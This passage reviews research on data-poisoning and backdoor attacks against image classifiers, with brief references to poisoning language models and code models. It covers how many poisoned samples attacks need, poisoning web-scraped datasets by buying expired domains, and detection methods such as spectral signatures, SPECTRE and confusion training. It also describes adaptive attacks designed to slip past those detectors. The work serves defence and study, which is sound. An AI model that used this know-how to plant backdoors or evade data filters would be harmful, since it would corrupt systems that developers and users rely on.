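| Backdoor, changed labels, from scratch | 250 | 50,000 | 0.5% | 100% | Wang, Li and Wong |
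| Backdoor, chosen captions, contrastive | 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 50% | Carlini and Terzis |
| Backdoor, changed labels, simple classifiers | 400 | 8,000 | 5% | 97–100% | Khan and Abusaqer |
| Hidden class, changed labels | 5,000 | 50,000 | 10% | 93% | Yang and colleagues |

Khan and Abusaqer's evaluation, posted in September 2026, is the most recent but also one of the least informative about the minimum number of poisoned images. They poisoned 400, 800 and 1,600 of 8,000 small greyscale images (5%, 10% and 20%) and got attack success rates between 96.7% and 100%. They used a visible white square of 3 by 3 pixels as the trigger, one target class and one fixed random seed. The classifiers were logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest, none of which is a neural network. Since the attack nearly always worked even with 400 poisoned images, the test can't show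 how few would have been enough.

An attacker needs to poison many more images to reduce a classifier's overall accuracy. In the same evaluation, Khan and Abusaqer gave random wrong labels to 1,600 of the 8,000 handwritten digits. Logistic regression lost 7 percentage points of accuracy and the random forest lost less than one.

### The number or the share?

Researchers usually state the amount of poison as a percentage of the training images. A developer can lower that percentage by collecting more clean images, but this only helps if the attack depends on the percentage rather than the number of poisoned images.

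Carlini and Terzis fixed the number of backdoor images and varied the size of the training set from 50,000 to 3 million images. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about equally strong at every size, although the poisoned share of the training set fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it stayed strong up to a million images and weakened at two and three million. They suggest that once the network has seen a threshold number of poisoned images, adding more clean ones makes little difference.

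In this series, the researchers measured how much more similar the features of two images become when both carry the trigger, relative to the normal spread of similarities between images. Measuring success rates directly would have meant training too many models, and they found that this similarity predicts well whether two images get the same class. Their attacks on single photographs fit the threshold idea less neatly. Fifteen poisoned images in 15 million, the same share as three in 3 million, worked half as often. With 32 trained models, chance could explain much of that gap.

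In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues kept the share of poisoned images at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000, which raised the number of poisoned images from 5 to 500. The success rate of feature collision rose from 46% to 78%, and that of a clean-label backdoor rose from 6% to 92%, but Convex Polytope's fell from 100% to 26%. The share alone can't explain these changes because it stayed constant, and neither can the number alone, because Convex Polytope became less successful as the number grew. They concluded that attacks can't be compared by percentage alone.

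Neither experiment varied the number of poisoned images and the size of the training set separately for an ordinary labelled classifier trained from scratch, but comparisons between datasets provide some evidence. Geiping and colleagues needed 500 poisoned images for 90% success on CIFAR-10 and about 640 for 80% on ImageNet. With 50 poisoned images, Souri and colleagues got 70% success on CIFAR-10 and 50% on ImageNet. In both cases, the poisoned share of the training set was at least twenty times smaller on ImageNet, yet success was only 10 or 20 percentage points lower. ImageNet also has larger pictures and more classes, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the share, but the results would be surprising if success depended mainly on it.

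Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that, for language models, the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changes with the size of the training set. Fine-tuning tests in *SilentCall* (2026) gave consistent results.

The theoretical case for the share comes from Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. Suppose that the most data-efficient learning method needs n clean images to classify a given picture correctly, and that the training set has N images. The conjecture is that no defence can tolerate more than roughly

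N / n

poisoned images, up to a constant factor. Once one image in every n is poisoned, any sample large enough to learn from will probably contain some poison. If a task takes 1,000 images to learn, a set of 50,000 could tolerate something like 50 poisoned ones, and doubling the set would double that number. The three researchers proved this for several simplified problems, with a poisoner who knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove images as well as add them.

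This doesn't contradict the experiments, because N/n is a limit on the best possible defence. Ordinary training has no defence against poison and can fail far below that limit. Three hundred images could therefore corrupt it at every training-set size tested, even though the best possible defence would tolerate more poison as the set grew.

At the other extreme, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that one poisoned example can be enough. For a linear classifier, their attacker picks a random direction in the space of pixel values and places one example at distance r along it. Adding a multiple of that example to any image then triggers the backdoor. The proof requires

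r > ½ (NτR + √(N²τ²R² + 4/C)),

where

- N is the number of training examples;
- R is a bound on the length of a clean example, taken as a list of pixel values;
- τ is a bound on how closely any clean example lines up with the attacker's direction (the cosine of the angle);
- C is the weight that training gives to errors, as opposed to keeping the parameters small.

For a large training set, this is about NτR, so the attacker needs only one example but has to make it stronger as the set grows. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 pixel values each, τ would be about 0.09 and the example would have to be about 4,500 times as long as R, far longer than any picture with normal brightness values. Much weaker examples gave 100% success in tests that included MNIST and CIFAR-10, but Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a filter would catch them.

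The requirement is much weaker if there is a direction in which clean images never vary, such as a pixel that is always black. Then r only has to exceed 1/√C, however large the training set is. This fits the density argument in the previous section, since a good trigger moves images to where there are almost no clean images to dilute the backdoor. That is probably the best explanation of why, for backdoors, the number of poisoned images matters more than their share of the training set.

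### What moves the number

Percentages can also mislead because researchers calculate them differently. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines the poisoning rate as the share of the target class that the attacker replaces. In its example of 4,003 flower photographs in five classes, a rate of 10% means 67 to 98 poisoned images, or about 2% of the whole set. In CIFAR-10, which has ten equal classes, the same rate is 1% of the set, and with 1,000 equal classes it would be 0.01%.

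When the researchers poisoned 10% of the target class, their attacks succeeded between 6% and 90% of the time, depending on the trigger, the dataset and the network. A black square on the flower photographs worked 75% of the time with ResNet-50 but 33% with NasNet-Mobile, a smaller network. A faint sine wave across the whole picture needed the fewest poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, it was already very effective when they replaced 2% of the truck class, or roughly 60 of 30,000 training images. They chose trucks because that class was the hardest to attack.

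The source of the poisoned images also matters. When Truong and colleagues put the sine wave on CIFAR-10 images from a single class, ResNet-50 gave the chosen answer 58% of the time. Taking the same number of images from all the other classes raised this to 97%. They suspect the network learns the trigger better when it is the only thing the poisoned images have in common.

The effect of image size is less clear. A larger picture gives a clean-label poisoner more pixels to change. When Souri and colleagues limited changes to 8 brightness levels per pixel, 50 poisoned images worked 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 40% on ImageNet. But with a limit of 16, CIFAR-10 was the easier target. Truong and colleagues' visible trigger, a black square, worked about equally well with ResNet-50 on 224-pixel flower images and 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images.

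The size of the patch and of the network can matter more than the number of poisoned images. Carlini and Terzis found that in 224-by-224-pixel images, a 2-by-2-pixel patch didn't work, a 4-by-4 patch began to work, and a 16-by-16 patch worked better still, though it covered less than 1% of the image. They always managed to plant the backdoor in a network with 30 million parameters, but never in one with 1 million.

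### Do the attacks survive normal training?

Schwarzschild and colleagues object that many published poisoning budgets hold only in the settings where the attacks were first tested. They reproduced several attacks under nearly the original conditions, then changed one aspect of the test at a time, usually running 100 trials for each version.

| Change | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor |
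|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original test | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| Victim uses ResNet-18 | 4% | 88% (as in the original) | 80% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 | 7% | 80% | 10% |
| Features learned from a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% |
| Random crops and flips, normalised data, standard optimiser | 51% | 12% | 1% |
| Chosen photograph mirrored after training | 7% | 40% | not tested |

The mirrored photograph is a serious problem for anyone hoping to hide a physical object, since a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice. The researchers also say that results depend heavily on the pair of classes, but their own figures show a smaller effect. The pairs from the original papers gave 80% for feature collision and 83% for Convex Polytope, slightly less than random pairs did.

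A common benchmark limited pixel changes to at most 8. When the victim trained only the last layer on features that the attacker knew, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time with 25 poisoned images among 2,500. If the attacker didn't know the network, this fell to 8.5%. When the victim trained from scratch, 500 poisoned images among 50,000 worked only 2% of the time.

But gradient matching, the newest method tested in the same benchmark, still worked in 26% of the trials where models were trained from scratch. That figure is an average over one architecture that the attacker had prepared for and two others. The researchers concluded that some recent methods should worry practitioners.

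The generated images of 2024 are a stronger reply, since they work on networks trained from scratch with a tenth as many poisoned images. They don't fully answer the objection about unknown networks. Fifty images prepared on ResNet-18 succeeded 37.5% of the time against the similar ResNet-34, but even 100 succeeded only 14% of the time against MobileNet-V2. Mixup, a form of augmentation that blends pairs of training images, cut the success rate on ResNet-18 from 70% to 40%. The attacker also needs most of the victim's training set to train the diffusion model.

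The objection applies less to poisoners who control labels or captions, because they don't have to hide a delicate pattern of features in a correctly labelled picture. But retraining can weaken their backdoors. When Truong and colleagues briefly retrained their poisoned networks on a smaller set of clean images, the average attack success rate fell to 18% or less for every combination of trigger and network in their main comparison. In a further test, retraining didn't always remove the backdoor if the trigger covered the whole picture and was strong enough.

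Schwarzschild and colleagues also doubted that an outsider could place enough images. They searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the most common website supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. Even an attacker who controlled 10% of one ImageNet class would have only 0.01% of the dataset, far less than most researchers had tested. But 0.01% of ImageNet is about 130 images, and Souri and colleagues later succeeded on ImageNet with 50.

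### How an outsider could place the images

An outsider can get poisoned pictures into some of the largest datasets by buying expired domain names. Datasets such as LAION-400M contain only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from the original sites. Whoever buys an expired domain can put different pictures at the old addresses. The buyer can't edit the captions, but can choose domains whose captions already mention the target class.

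Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for a year. This is far more images than any successful attack in the table used. Datasets of labelled faces are exposed too. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.17% of VGG Face, or about 4,400 images. New datasets are no safer, because collecting one takes so long that some domains expire before release. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000.

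To test the effect without harming anyone, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a contrastive model on it. The model misclassified a chosen photograph in 60% of cases, though this is a rough figure from one model and ten target classes. In a second test, they tried to make an image filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe, and more than 90% of attempts succeeded.

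They also bought some expired domains and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that somebody had already done this and found none in LAION-400M. In a smaller dataset, they found one suspicious domain, but its new owner was only showing advertisements.

The researchers propose publishing a cryptographic hash with each address, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. They report that the maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted such checks, but that three datasets released later had none. However, the checks also reject a picture even if a website has only resized it or compressed it again. By April 2022, months after LAION-400M was released, about 175 million of its roughly 400 million images had changed, but the researchers found nothing malicious among the domains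 they sampled.

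## How can poisoned images be found without a trusted sample?

A developer who can't vouch for any of their training images can still look for images that stand out from others in the same class, but ordinary images also differ from each other. If a hundred dog photographs have a tennis ball in one corner, a poisoner may have added it, or they may be ordinary photographs of dogs with their toys. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that the problem has no well-defined answer without assumptions about the data or the attack, so every detector relies on some.

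Detection methods most commonly assume that a network trained on the suspect images computes different features for poisoned and clean ones. The developer trains a first network only to extract these features, removes the images whose features look suspicious, and trains a new network on the rest.

Two rates describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of poisoned images that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that it flags. When poisoned images are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag mostly clean images. Suppose a detector flags all 150 poisoned images in a set of 50,000 and has a false-alarm rate of 2%. It also flags about 1,000 clean images, which make up nearly nine in ten of the images it flags.

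### Splitting each class in two

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduces activation clustering, a method that looks for differences in why a network gives images the same label. A backdoored network labels an ordinary speed-limit sign "speed limit" because the sign has the features of one, but it gives a stop sign with a sticker the same label because it detects the features of a stop sign plus the sticker.

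1. Train a network on the suspect set.
2. Run every training image through the network and record the outputs of the last hidden layer. These are the image's features.
3. Take one class at a time and compress the features to ten numbers per image.
4. Split the class into two clusters with k-means. This method moves two centres around until each image belongs to the nearer centre and each centre is the average of its images.
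5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even for a clean class. Chen and colleagues tried three tests, the simplest of which compares the clusters' sizes. When they poisoned 15% of a class, the smaller cluster held about 15% of the images, while in clean classes it held at least 30%. A second test measures how distinct the two clusters are, but its scores for poisoned and clean classes overlapped slightly.

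In the most reliable test, which also takes the most computing, the developer trains another network without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the images in that cluster. Let l be the number of images that the new network gives their existing label, and p the number that it gives the most common other label. If l/p is below 1, the cluster is probably poisoned. In the image tests, this ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

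On MNIST, with 10% of each class poisoned (roughly 6,000 images), activation clustering sorted 99.97% of images correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. On American traffic signs, with 15% or 33% of a class poisoned, it sorted every image correctly. These are large amounts of poison. Chen and colleagues couldn't get the traffic-sign backdoor to work at all with 10% or less of the target class poisoned.

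The researchers also tested whether the method fails on a class that already contains several kinds of image. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with fours, fives and sixes. Accuracy was still 99.9%. Their explanation is that the network had to learn to tell a four from a seven, but had no reason to tell a seven from an eight because both had the same label.

### Scoring images along one direction

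Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each image a score instead of assigning it to a cluster. After training a network on the suspect set, they take each class in turn, average its features, and find the direction v in which the features vary most. The score of image xᵢ is its squared projection on that direction:

score = ((f(xᵢ) − m) · v)²,

where f(xᵢ) is the image's list of features and m is the class average. The developer must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images. The program removes one and a half times that many from every class, highest scores first, and trains a new network.

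A small example shows when this works. Suppose the clean features of a class have variance 1 in every direction, and the poisoned features have the same spread around a point 10 units away. Let e be the poisoned share of the class. The class average then lies 10e units from the clean centre and 10(1 − e) units from the poisoned centre. Along the line between the centres, the gap adds

(1 − e)(10e)² + e(10(1 − e))² = e(1 − e) × 100

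to the variance.

If 5% of a class of 5,000 images is poisoned, the 250 poisoned images add 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75 to the variance along the line. The total there is 5.75, compared with 1 in every other direction, so the line is clearly the direction of greatest variance. Poisoned images lie about 9.5 units from the class average and score around 90, while a typical clean image scores around 1.

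With 25 poisoned images, or 0.5%, the poison adds only about 0.5 to the variance, for a total of 1.5. This would still be the largest variance if clean features varied equally in all directions, but real features vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose this is a class of dogs, and the features have a variance of 3 along a direction that separates close-ups of faces from pictures of whole bodies. The 250 poisoned images still determine the main direction, because their total of 5.75 is more than 3, but 25 are too few. The program then scores images by how much of the dog they show, and the poisoned ones get ordinary scores. They are still as far from the clean images as before, and anyone who knew the right direction could pick them out almost perfectly.

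Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups whenever

d² ≥ 6σ² / e,

where d is the distance between the group averages and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. In the example, with σ² = 1 and d = 10, this guarantee starts at a share of 6%. The method can work below that, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they made no effort to find the best constant.

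They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a single pixel or a small shape as the trigger. In a ResNet, with 500 poisoned images (1% of the training set), it never missed more than 7. With 250 (0.5%), it usually missed only a few, but once missed 57. In one test on VGG, a different network design, it missed 23 of 500. After retraining, the network assigned triggered images to the target class about as often as a network trained without poisoned images did.

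The published procedure discards many clean images. At the higher rate, it removes 750 images from each of ten classes, and at least 7,000 of those 7,500 are clean, a false-alarm rate of about 14%. The networks lost almost no accuracy, but the loss might be greater for a developer with less data.

### Rescaling the features first

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the problem in the example is common in practice. They planted a single-pixel backdoor in CIFAR-10 with 125 poisoned images (0.25%), and it worked 63% of the time. After they cleaned the data with spectral signatures and retrained, it worked 83% of the time, because the filter had removed clean images and left the poisoned ones.

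SPECTRE rescales the features so that clean images vary equally in every direction. In the dog example, this reduces the variance of 3 to 1 and leaves the variance of 1.5 in the poisoned direction unchanged, so the poisoned direction becomes the main one. But the developer doesn't know which images are clean. Rescaling by the ordinary covariance of the whole class, including the poison, would make both variances 1 and leave no main direction. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate of the covariance, which a small group of outliers can't shift far. In the test with 125 images, rescaling by the robust covariance caught 124 of them, compared with 51 for the ordinary covariance.

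1. Project the features of a class onto the k directions in which they vary most. This step is there because a robust estimate needs a number of images that grows with the square of the number of features. The network computed 4,096 features per image, and each class had only 5,000 clean images.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean majority robustly, and rescale all the features with them.
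3. Give each image the score hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(4(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1)). Here h is the image's rescaled features, Σ is their covariance over the whole class, I is the identity matrix, ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q.
4. Remove one and a half times the expected number of poisoned images, highest scores first.

The matrix Q gives more weight to directions that still have extra variance after the rescaling. The score is a compromise between an image's squared distance from the centre and its squared projection on the main direction. Hayase and colleagues found that either measure alone can fail, depending on how many directions the poison is spread over. No single k worked for every attack, so the program tries many values and keeps the one with the highest average score. It identifies the target class in the same way, and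 did so correctly for every attack that worked more than a third of the time.

SPECTRE caught at least 98% of the poisoned images in twelve tests on CIFAR-10, which used pixel or wave-pattern triggers and poisoned 125 to 500 images (0.25% to 1% of the training set). It also caught every poisoned image in nine tests of a clean-label backdoor, which used 62 to 250 of them. In one of those nine tests, spectral signatures had found 1 of 125. SPECTRE wrongly flagged no more than about 0.5% of the training set. However, the tests gave SPECTRE the true number of poisoned images, which a developer would have to guess. Hayase and colleagues report that the results don't depend much on the number supplied.

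Other researchers have had less success with SPECTRE. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) describes an attack on distilled datasets, which are training sets that a program has compressed into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE separated the poison well on pictures of house numbers, but on STL10, another image collection, its accuracy never exceeded 50%, even with the target class already known.

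### Looking for sharp edges

A detector can also examine the pixels without using the network. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park et al., 2021) applies the discrete cosine transform, which is also used in JPEG compression, to rewrite each image as a sum of waves. Ordinary photographs are mostly low frequencies, which represent gradual changes of colour, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. High frequencies represent sharp edges. A pasted patch has hard edges, and blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels less alike, so both produce unusually strong high frequencies.

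To turn this into a detector, they randomly altered copies of clean images with rectangles, noise, shadows or a faint second picture. They then trained a network to distinguish the originals from the copies by their frequencies. The training data did not include the triggers used in the tests.

The detector judges each image separately, so the poisoning rate doesn't affect its accuracy. The researchers tested it on sets in which half the images had a trigger, and it caught 98.5% of the images with triggers on average. Judging by their accuracy figures, its false-alarm rate was about 2% on CIFAR-10, 12% on German traffic signs and just over 1% on photographs of faces.

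This method still needs some trusted data, because the detector is trained on clean images, which need to resemble the suspect ones. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 still caught at least 96% of the triggered traffic signs, but its accuracy of around 68% implies that it also flagged over 60% of the clean signs. A poisoner can also use smooth triggers, which lack strong high frequencies. Zeng and colleagues designed such triggers and found that a detector trained on strong ones could recognise weaker ones.

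### Making the network unlearn everything else

All of these detectors rely on traits that the poison happens to have. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, point out that developers control the training and can use it to make the poison easier to detect. Their method, confusion training, produces a network that is useless as a classifier but still recognises triggers.

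They start with a network trained normally on the suspect set and continue training it on two batches at a time. One batch comes from the suspect set with its labels unchanged. The other contains clean images with random wrong labels, which the program draws afresh each time so that the network can't memorise them. The loss is

[L(suspect batch) + 19 × L(mislabelled clean batch)] / 20.

The heavily weighted wrong labels make the network lose the link between what an image shows and its class. But none of the mislabelled images has the trigger, so the network keeps the link between the trigger and the target class. After this training, the program flags an image if the network still predicts its label.

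The full method runs for six rounds. After each of the first five, the program keeps only the images with the lowest loss for the next round, from half of the set after the first to a hundredth after the fifth, so poisoned images make up a growing share of those that remain. It flags images only in classes whose features seem to form two groups. The procedure takes about twice as long as spectral signatures.

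Confusion training also needs some clean images, though not their labels. Qi and colleagues used 2,000 by default. With only 250, the method still caught over 84% of the poisoned images in every attack on CIFAR-10, but in one attack it wrongly flagged 21% of the clean images. Losing that many clean images did little harm, as retrained networks still had over 91% accuracy on clean data. The method also worked on ImageNet, a larger dataset. With 1% of the 1.3 million images poisoned, it caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean ones.

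### The detectors on the same attacks

Qi and colleagues also ran the older detectors on the same poisoned data, at much lower poisoning rates than Chen and colleagues used. Each cell gives the detection rate and then the false-alarm rate, averaged over three runs. In the blending attack, the trigger is a faint second picture laid over the whole image.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Frequency | Confusion training |
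|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no poison | 0 | – / 3.5% | – / 15% | – / 7.5% | – / 0.8% | – / 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 150 (0.3%) | 100% / 2.5% | 100% / 4.2% | 100% / 2.0% | 100% / 0.8% | 100% / 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, blending | 150 (0.3%) | 66% / 3.6% | 92% / 4.2% | 100% / 2.0% | 91% / 0.8% | 100% / 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label backdoor | 150 (0.3%) | 0% / 5.6% | 59% / 4.3% | 100% / 2.0% | 100% / 0.8% | 100% / 0.7% |
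| CIFAR-10, adaptive patch | 150 (0.3%) | 0% / 2.8% | 1% / 4.5% | 78% / 2.0% | 65% / 1.2% | 96% / 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive blending | 150 (0.3%) | 0% / 3.6% | 52% / 4.4% | 90% / 2.0% | 78% / 1.0% | 96% / 3.5% |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | about 390 (1%) | 97% / 7.1% | 98% / 38% | 98% / 7.1% | 100% / 34% | 100% / 0% |
| Traffic signs, adaptive blending | about 200 (0.5%) | 0% / 6.9% | 43% / 18% | 0% / 3.5% | 80% / 34% | 98% / 1.6% |

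Activation clustering was nearly perfect in 2018 but is unreliable here. SPECTRE works well on CIFAR-10 but misses the adaptive blending attack completely on traffic signs. The frequency detector raises many false alarms on traffic signs, probably because it was the ready-made one that Zeng and colleagues had published.

An attack can still work if a detector misses even a few poisoned images. The frequency detector missed about 14 of the 150 blended images in CIFAR-10, and the attack still succeeded 34% of the time on the retrained network. Spectral signatures missed about as many, but the attack success rate fell to 7%, so the effect must also depend on which images remain.

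The designers of confusion training ran this comparison themselves several years ago, before newer attacks such as the 2026 one that moves triggered images into sparse regions. Researchers still work on the older detectors, but not always for images. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, applies spectral signatures to models trained on program code.

### Poison that doesn't separate

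In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way to evade their detector, because a poisoner would have to make images whose features resemble those of the target class without knowing which network the developer would train or how they would train it.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, found a way to make poisoned images less separable from clean ones without predicting the features. They suggest that poisoned images normally separate because the network must give the trigger enough weight to overrule everything else in the picture, and because it can learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to the rest of the task. Their adaptive attacks counteract both effects.

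The poisoner adds the trigger to images from all classes but gives only some of them the target label. The others keep their true labels, so the network can't fit the data using the trigger alone and has to combine it with the real content of the image. Because this also weakens the backdoor, the poisoner uses faint, partial triggers in training and a stronger one at test time. In the blending version, the trigger is a picture cut into 16 pieces. Each training image gets a random half of the pieces at 15% opacity, and the test images get the whole picture at 20%.

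On CIFAR-10, the researchers added the trigger to 150 images with the target label (0.3% of the training set) and to another 150 or 300 images that kept their correct labels, then trained a small 20-layer network. Activation clustering found none of the 150 images with the target label, spectral signatures found 10% to 13%, and SPECTRE found at most 7%. After SPECTRE cleaned the data, the blending version of the attack still succeeded 69% of the time and the patch version 95%. SPECTRE caught at least 96% of the poisoned images in six older attacks. Using less poison isn't enough to escape SPECTRE, which still caught 84% of the poisoned images in an ordinary blending attack that used only 50.

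Without any defence, the blending version of these attacks succeeds only 76.5% of the time, compared with 89% for ordinary blending. The attacks also become much easier to detect when the training set contains around 1,000 mislabelled images, because the network then learns a strong signal for the trigger anyway.

The developer can respond by examining the features of a different network. In the table above, SPECTRE caught 78% and 90% of the adaptive poison on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-18, which has about 40 times as many parameters as the 20-layer network. The two experiments also used different numbers of correctly labelled images, so network size may not explain the whole improvement. The larger network didn't help on traffic signs, where SPECTRE found none of the adaptive poison.

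Confusion training works better because it doesn't need the features of poisoned and clean images to separate. It caught at least 94% of the adaptive poison on both datasets. It assumes that a network can learn the trigger without learning the classes, and its designers tested two attacks meant to break that assumption. In one, the trigger changed each image's label to the next class, so the label depended on both the trigger and the true class. In the other, the trigger was a rotation of the image. With 500 poisoned images (1%), detection fell to 87% and 84%, though retrained networks gave the attacker's answer less than 8% of the time. The designers stress that the method has no guarantee and that stronger attacks may follow.

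### Poison designed to pass the filter

Any fixed rule for removing outliers is vulnerable to a poisoner who knows it, because they can optimise for the most harmful examples that still pass. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents three attacks that get past a broad range of filters. These filters detect outliers by distance to nearest neighbours, by training loss, or by singular-value decomposition, which spectral signatures also use. With 3% of the data poisoned, error rose from 3% to 24% for a spam classifier and from 12% to 29% for a film-review classifier.

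Those results are on text, and the attacks aim to lower a classifier's overall accuracy. A developer with reliable test data would notice an eightfold rise in errors, whereas an image backdoor leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. A filter that uses the features of a deep network is also harder to evade, because the poison changes what the network learns. Koh and colleagues also found that many older attacks failed against the same filters, so filtering does at least make poisoning harder. But their results are a good reason not to trust a detector that has been tested only on attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

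### Clean labels without a trigger

The papers on these five detectors are all about backdoors, in which many poisoned images share a trigger. The attacks by Shafahi et al. and Geiping et al. change how the classifier labels a single photograph. They use no trigger, and their poisoned images have correct labels.

When the feature extractor is fixed, a poisoned frog made by feature collision should be conspicuous, because it has the label "frog" and the features of an aeroplane. But a class may contain only one such image. In Shafahi and colleagues' test with dogs and fish, only one of the 901 images in the affected class was poisoned. At the distance in the earlier example, a single image would add about 0.11 to the variance, too little to determine the main direction.

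A detector that examines each image's neighbours doesn't have this problem. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes one, called deep k-nearest-neighbours, designed to counter feature collision and Convex Polytope attacks. For each image, it finds the training images with the most similar features, and removes the image if its label differs from most of theirs. For example, it removes a poisoned image labelled "frog" if most of its neighbours are labelled "aeroplane".

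If the developer trains every layer, the evidence may disappear. Shafahi and colleagues saw their poisoned frogs move back among the other frogs during training, so both the neighbours and the main direction would look normal. Gradient matching isn't designed to produce unusual features. Confusion training seems unlikely to help either, because these images share no trigger for the network to keep recognising. The frequency detector might pick up the pixel changes, but Zeng and colleagues didn't design it for this kind of attack.

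*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) provides the closest test. The poisoner uses a trigger at test time but keeps it out of the training set. The poisoned training images look like ordinary members of the target class, but their features resemble those of triggered images from another class. The paper used spectral signatures to flag 135 images in a class with 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes, the method found none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it found almost half. Flagging 135 images at random would have found about 15.

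## What do trusted images and guarantees add to detection?

False alarms become an even bigger problem when poison is rare. Suppose a poisoner hides 25 images in a training set of 50,000 (0.05%). A detector that catches 90% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones will flag about 22 poisoned images and 500 clean ones, so only about 4% of the flagged images are poisoned. To raise that share to half, the developer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.045%, far lower than most detectors achieve.

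The developer could delete all 522 images and lose 1% of the data, which rarely matters when every class is large. Asking people to sort the flagged images is not very reliable. In a study cited by *SAGE*, 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had altered features but correct labels.

A set of trusted images can lower the false-alarm rate because it gives the detector a sample of how clean images normally vary. But the set has to be clean. In another test that *SAGE* cites, five defences of this kind failed once slightly less than 1% of their supposedly clean images were poisoned. For the frequency detector, one poisoned image among 100 made the results worse than random guessing.

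If a share q of the training set is poisoned, the probability that m randomly chosen images are all clean is about (1 − q)^m. At a poisoning rate of 1%, that is 82% for 20 images, 37% for 100 and practically zero for 1,000. A developer who takes trusted images from the suspect set therefore has to check each one carefully, which is feasible only for a small number.

### Comparing images with known poison

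*SAGE* needs very few trusted images because it also uses poisoned examples. For CIFAR-10, the developer supplies 20 clean images, two from each class, and two images that an expert has confirmed as poisoned.

1. Train a feature extractor on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, so that images of the same class get similar features.
2. For each suspect image, measure its similarity sⱼ to every verified image j, using the cosine of the angle between their features.
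3. Compute the score Σ exp(τsⱼ)vⱼ / Σ exp(τsⱼ), where vⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. Remove the suspect image if the score is at least 0.5.

The number τ, learned in the first step, determines how much the most similar images dominate the score. Clean examples outnumber poisoned ones ten to one, so a suspect image is flagged only if it is clearly more similar to the poisoned examples than to the clean ones. If it is equally similar to all the clean examples and equally similar to both poisoned ones, the two similarities must differ by at least ln(10)/τ, or about 0.18 for τ = 13, one of the values in the paper. The method fits nothing to the 22 images, so it can't overfit to them.

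The main tests used feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching, which target single photographs and which most detectors don't address. With 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 (1%), SAGE found between 96% and 100% of them on average and wrongly removed 0.5% to 1% of the clean images. Gradient matching succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% with SAGE. Each of these figures comes from 20 trials. Deep k-nearest-neighbours, which compares an image's label with its neighbours' labels, found at most 219 of the 500 (44%) on average.

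In the gradient-matching tests, clean accuracy fell from about 95% to 90%. Removing images probably wasn't the main cause, since accuracy fell just as much with deep k-nearest-neighbours, which removed only 205 to 242 images in the same tests.

SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 poisoned images (0.25% of the training set). But the success rate of Bullseye Polytope still fell from 30% to 10%. On CIFAR-10, the researchers also tested SAGE against four clean-label trigger attacks with 500 poisoned images each. These attacks still succeeded between 13% and 46% of the time after cleaning and retraining.

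The hardest part may be finding the first two poisoned images. If 500 of the 50,000 images are poisoned, an inspector who checks them at random and recognises every poisoned one would need to check about 200 on average to find two. With only 25 poisoned, the average is about 3,800. An inspector who misses most of the poison would need to check far more. The researchers suggest that forensic work after an incident could supply the examples.

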